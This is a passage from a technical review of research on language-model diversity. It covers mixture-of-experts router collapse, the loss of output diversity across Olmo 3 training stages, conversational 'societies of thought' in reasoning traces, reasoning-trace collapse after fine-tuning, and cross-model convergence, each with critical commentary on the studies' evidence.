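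They also pretrained a version that steered each series towards particular experts according to four properties, including its seasonality and trend strength. Its routing consistency fell only from about 0.90 to 0.84, even without steering during fine-tuning. Roles that match real differences in the data therefore seem to last longer than roles that emerge by chance. But routing consistency doesn't measure how specialised a model is. If two experts swapped roles completely, consistency would fall even though the model was just as specialised.

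### When a router neglects some experts

A router that uses very few experts for each token can reflect specialisation, if different tokens go to different experts, or router collapse, if nearly all tokens go to the same few. A load-balancing loss can even out the experts' total use, but it doesn't ensure that the work is divided sensibly.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied why collapse lasts. Consider a router with two experts, and let p be the probability of the neglected one. If using it more would reduce the loss, p grows at the rate

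2p²(1 − p)² · advantage,

where the advantage measures how much better the neglected expert is for that input. The small probability slows recovery twice. It reduces the neglected expert's influence on the loss, and so the router's training signal, and it also reduces how much a given change in the router's score alters p. With the same advantage, p grows about 80 times more slowly at 0.01 than at 0.1. The time to recover is roughly proportional to 1/p, so an expert that starts with a tenth of the probability needs about ten times as long.

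With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If the dominant experts are also the worst ones for the input, the router moves probability away from them, and some of it goes to the neglected expert. Cutting that expert's starting probability to a tenth then adds only a fixed amount of time to its recovery.

Xu and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model whose experts can freely adapt, every expert's probability eventually settles above zero. If the experts learn slowly, the router can stay close to collapse for a long time first. Recovery may be harder in real routers, because they use only the top few experts, and an expert that never ranks among them gets no training signal.

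The researchers tested part of the theory in a small language model with eight experts per layer. They suppressed one expert's average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, resumed training and waited for it to return to 5%. Ordinary runs took 796 steps on average, counting runs that hadn't recovered by step 1,024 as taking that long. They then removed the difference between the router's training signals for the suppressed expert and a dominant one, on the class of text where the suppressed expert had been most active. Recovery took 44 steps longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 58. That difference therefore helps an expert recover, but most of the recovery in this test happened without it.

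Restoring varied routing may not improve a model. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained a small system with seven experts to recognise emotions from speech, text and recorded movement. They measured the effective number of experts per input, which is 3 when the router divides its weight evenly among three experts. This number was 1.88 in the basic system, and in the most extreme run the router's first choice was one of the same two experts for 99.1% of test examples. When the system combined information from the three sources before routing, the effective number rose to 3.25 and different emotions tended to go to different experts.

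Average accuracy over six runs was 66.5% before the change and 67.8% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to +7.3 points, so a gain of a few points is possible. Among the three basic runs with routing measurements, the most collapsed one was the most accurate. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz conclude that the router learned to treat inputs differently but the experts didn't learn different functions.

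That explanation is plausible, but neither measurement tests it directly. The effective number of experts measures how widely the router spreads its weight on one input. A router that sent each emotion to its own expert would score 1, although it would be highly specialised. Researchers could test whether the experts have different functions by sending the same input through each expert and comparing the predictions.

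## Observations of released models and their training stages

Some developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, and many of their models write out their reasoning, so researchers can measure how varied the answers are at each stage and examine what the reasoning contains. But because developers did not train these models to test what happens to diversity, researchers have little control over what changed between one model and the next.

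### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Researchers have compared diversity across training stages since at least *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), but different studies have blamed different stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, gives the most detailed comparison. It covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model:

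- The Think lineage begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning and answers from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training follows, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one, and then reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct lineage starts from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint. It adds fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources, then goes through the same two later stages.
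- The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions of value. The main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). A second measure, the Vendi score, converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different answers. The other two measures were the variety of word sequences and how much the answers contradicted one another.

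The table gives the average semantic diversity that remained after each stage, as a share of the base model's.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think lineage lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct lineage started from the Think checkpoint, and its own fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62%, which is why it seems to have lost less at that stage. Preference training then removed nearly all of that gain.

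On some tasks, diversity of wording and diversity of meaning moved in opposite directions. For stories, the final Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras suggest that the Think lineage lost diversity because its examples came from only two teachers. This is plausible, but the two lineages also differ in their starting checkpoint, their mix of subjects, their preference data and whether the examples contain reasoning. No run changed only the number of teachers, so the comparison shows at which stages diversity fell but can't establish why. The order of the stages also matters, since preference training may have reduced the Think model's diversity only slightly because little remained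 by then.

The study also didn't measure the teachers' own diversity, so the Think model may have lost variety that QwQ-32B and R1 had, or it may have copied teachers whose answers were already narrow. The second explanation would fit Zucchet and Linderman's results on low-entropy training text.

The RL-Zero figure needs similar caution. These models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. They may have kept their variety because training changed them so little, at least on this task.

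### Losing wrong answers or losing variety

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and nobody would want the mistakes back. To separate this effect from real narrowing, the study measured semantic diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all answers and once over the correct ones. The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is then

(fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers).

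The table applies this formula to the published measurements for the base model and the final Think model.

| Task | All answers, base → Think | Correct answers, base → Think | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% |
| Following format instructions | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
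| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

Most of the loss of variety on these tasks therefore came from narrowing among correct answers. The paper's text gives lower shares, including 38% for MBPP, but these don't match its measurements for the final models. HumanEval, another coding test, is an exception, since narrowing among correct programs made up only about 10% of the final Instruct model's loss. The base model rarely solved these problems, so nearly all of its variety was among incorrect programs.

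The calculation is approximate because it uses only problems with at least two correct answers, and the base model has fewer of those than the Think model. Embeddings also reflect a solution's wording, not just its method. For code, the researchers compared the structure of correct programs directly. On MBPP, the average difference fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the Think model's programs had become more alike in structure.

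Coverage rose on geometry even though variety fell, with pass@16 going from 50% for the base model to 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, saw pass@k fall during fine-tuning, and they add in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that reinforcement learning doesn't reverse the fall. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal such a fall in Olmo 3, especially as the later models are much more accurate on each attempt.

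The narrowing made repeated sampling less useful. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49% of problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

The loss is harder to judge on tasks without correct answers. On conversations about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, which was no longer true of the Instruct model's answers. This measure can't distinguish a real range of positions from simple inconsistency. For stories, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although a model acting as judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97%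 of the time. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening narrowed even in models whose training aimed to preserve diversity, so the usual measures of words and embeddings may miss some of the loss.

### Switching off the written reasoning

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might itself push every attempt towards the same answer. To test this, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model would answer immediately. Accuracy fell by between 8 and 32 points on the six tasks with checkable answers, but the answers to mathematics problems and contested questions were hardly more varied. On GSM8K, for example, semantic diversity rose from 0.051 to 0.052. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, not in the format.

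The conclusion doesn't hold for summaries. Without reasoning, semantic diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for news articles and from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, where the base model scored 0.353. The paper's statement that diversity never recovered is therefore too strong. But the news summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summaries only 50% of the time, down from 98%, so some of the added diversity was probably due to lower quality.

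The researchers deleted the reasoning before computing diversity, so all these measurements cover only final answers and could miss a lot of variety in the reasoning. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified the steps in several models' outputs and found that 18.8% of reasoning steps evaluated an idea or result, compared with 5.4% of steps in the final answers.

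### Several voices in one reasoning trace

A single reasoning trace can read like a discussion. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. For comparison they used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, instruction-tuned models that share base models with the first two. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judge:

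1. It counted conversational behaviours, such as asking and answering a question, changing approach, disagreeing, and reconciling two views.
2. It estimated how many perspectives took part in the trace.
3. It filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise.
4. It assigned every word to one of the perspectives.

On the same problems, after adjusting for length, R1's traces were more likely than V3's to contain questions with answers (by 35 percentage points), changes of approach (21 points) and reconciliations (19 points). The gaps between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger. In a sentence-rewriting task, the judge found seven perspectives in R1's trace and one in V3's. R1's seven included one that proposed alternatives and one that objected to changes of meaning.

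Kim and colleagues checked the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and it attributed 82% of the words correctly in debates between two people and 69% in debates among four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't measure how often the judge would find several voices in one person's notes. Someone working alone might also write "wait, that can't be right" when checking a calculation.

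The researchers then intervened inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and picked a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" when they mark surprise in conversation. At every token they changed the activity in one layer to

activity + s · v,

where v is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the intervention. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. With s = 10, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and with s = −10 it fell to 23.8%. The positive setting also increased all four conversational behaviours and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

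This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but it doesn't establish that debate is the reason. The same intervention added nearly six checks of the result per trace, so it may have helped mainly by making the model verify its work. The feature was also unusual. A randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than a random feature unrelated to conversation.

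Conversational reasoning can also emerge from a reward for correct answers. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only accuracy and format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common. Changes of approach increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. In a separate test, a small Llama model that first learned from written dialogues between several characters reached 40% accuracy after 150 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 18% for one that first learned from monologues about the same problems. Text from several speakers was also useful for training a single model in the distillation of debating agents.

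None of this requires separate processes inside the model. The same weights produce every word of a trace, and the wider range of active features could reflect a more varied text. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Their results support the more modest claim that one policy can express several voices in a single answer.

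A model can produce several voices in one trace and still vary little across attempts at the same input. It could generate the same debate every time and always reach the same conclusion. Olmo 3 may be an example. The final answers of its Think lineage became very similar, even though the lineage's teachers were R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models with many-voiced traces.

### Losing the reasoning trace

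Later fine-tuning can remove the reasoning traces themselves. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training answers contained explanations but no separate reasoning section, as is common in datasets companies use to adapt a model to their own needs. The researchers then measured how often each model wrote a complete, non-empty trace before answering.

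In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with a valid trace fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this decline. However, the training answers included explanations, so these models may have moved some of their reasoning from the trace into the answer.

The loss also spread to subjects outside the training data. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B still wrote a valid trace for 60% of problems and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have solved only about 53% of the problems without a valid trace. This suggests that the model could still reason well but did so less often, although it may also have skipped the trace more often on harder problems.

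Small details of the training format had a large effect. An R1-distilled Llama model stopped writing valid traces on chemistry when its training examples had no reasoning section, but kept them in 71% of its answers when each example had an empty one. For Qwen3-8B, leaving the section out worked better on GSM8K than leaving it empty. Olmo 3 wrote valid traces for about 60% of the chemistry questions with either format, and most of its failures were traces it started but didn't finish.

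Twist and colleagues also tried including an empty section but excluding it from the training loss, so that the model wasn't trained to leave it empty. This preserved many more traces in most cases. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini worked even better for the Llama model, which then wrote valid traces almost every time, but Olmo 3 wrote valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems after the same training. The tests used one answer per question and checked only whether a trace was present and complete, so they don't measure whether the surviving traces still contained several approaches.

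### Similar answers from different developers' models

Combining models from different developers may not produce a truly diverse ensemble if the models share much of their training, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a product description or a motto, with 50 responses per model. They measured the similarity of responses by comparing embeddings, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case.

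These figures are much higher than the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, partly because any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. For a metaphor about time, one response might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence.

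Some convergence remained after this correction. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. The metaphors are the most direct evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models and found that 90% compared time to a river, while under 5% used the second most common comparison, to a thief. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested with newer models. People often compare time to a river too, and without human responses to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

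The models had not become interchangeable either. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. They would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

An ensemble of such models would probably start with less variety than its size suggests, at least for creative requests. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models with more shared training disagree less, which is consistent with this. But neither paper on the Hivemind tested an ensemble, and models that choose the same metaphor may still solve a mathematics problem differently.

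Prompting can recover some of the missing variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, and the judge couldn't classify many of the new responses. There is therefore no clear evidence that the prompt widened the models' range of ideas.
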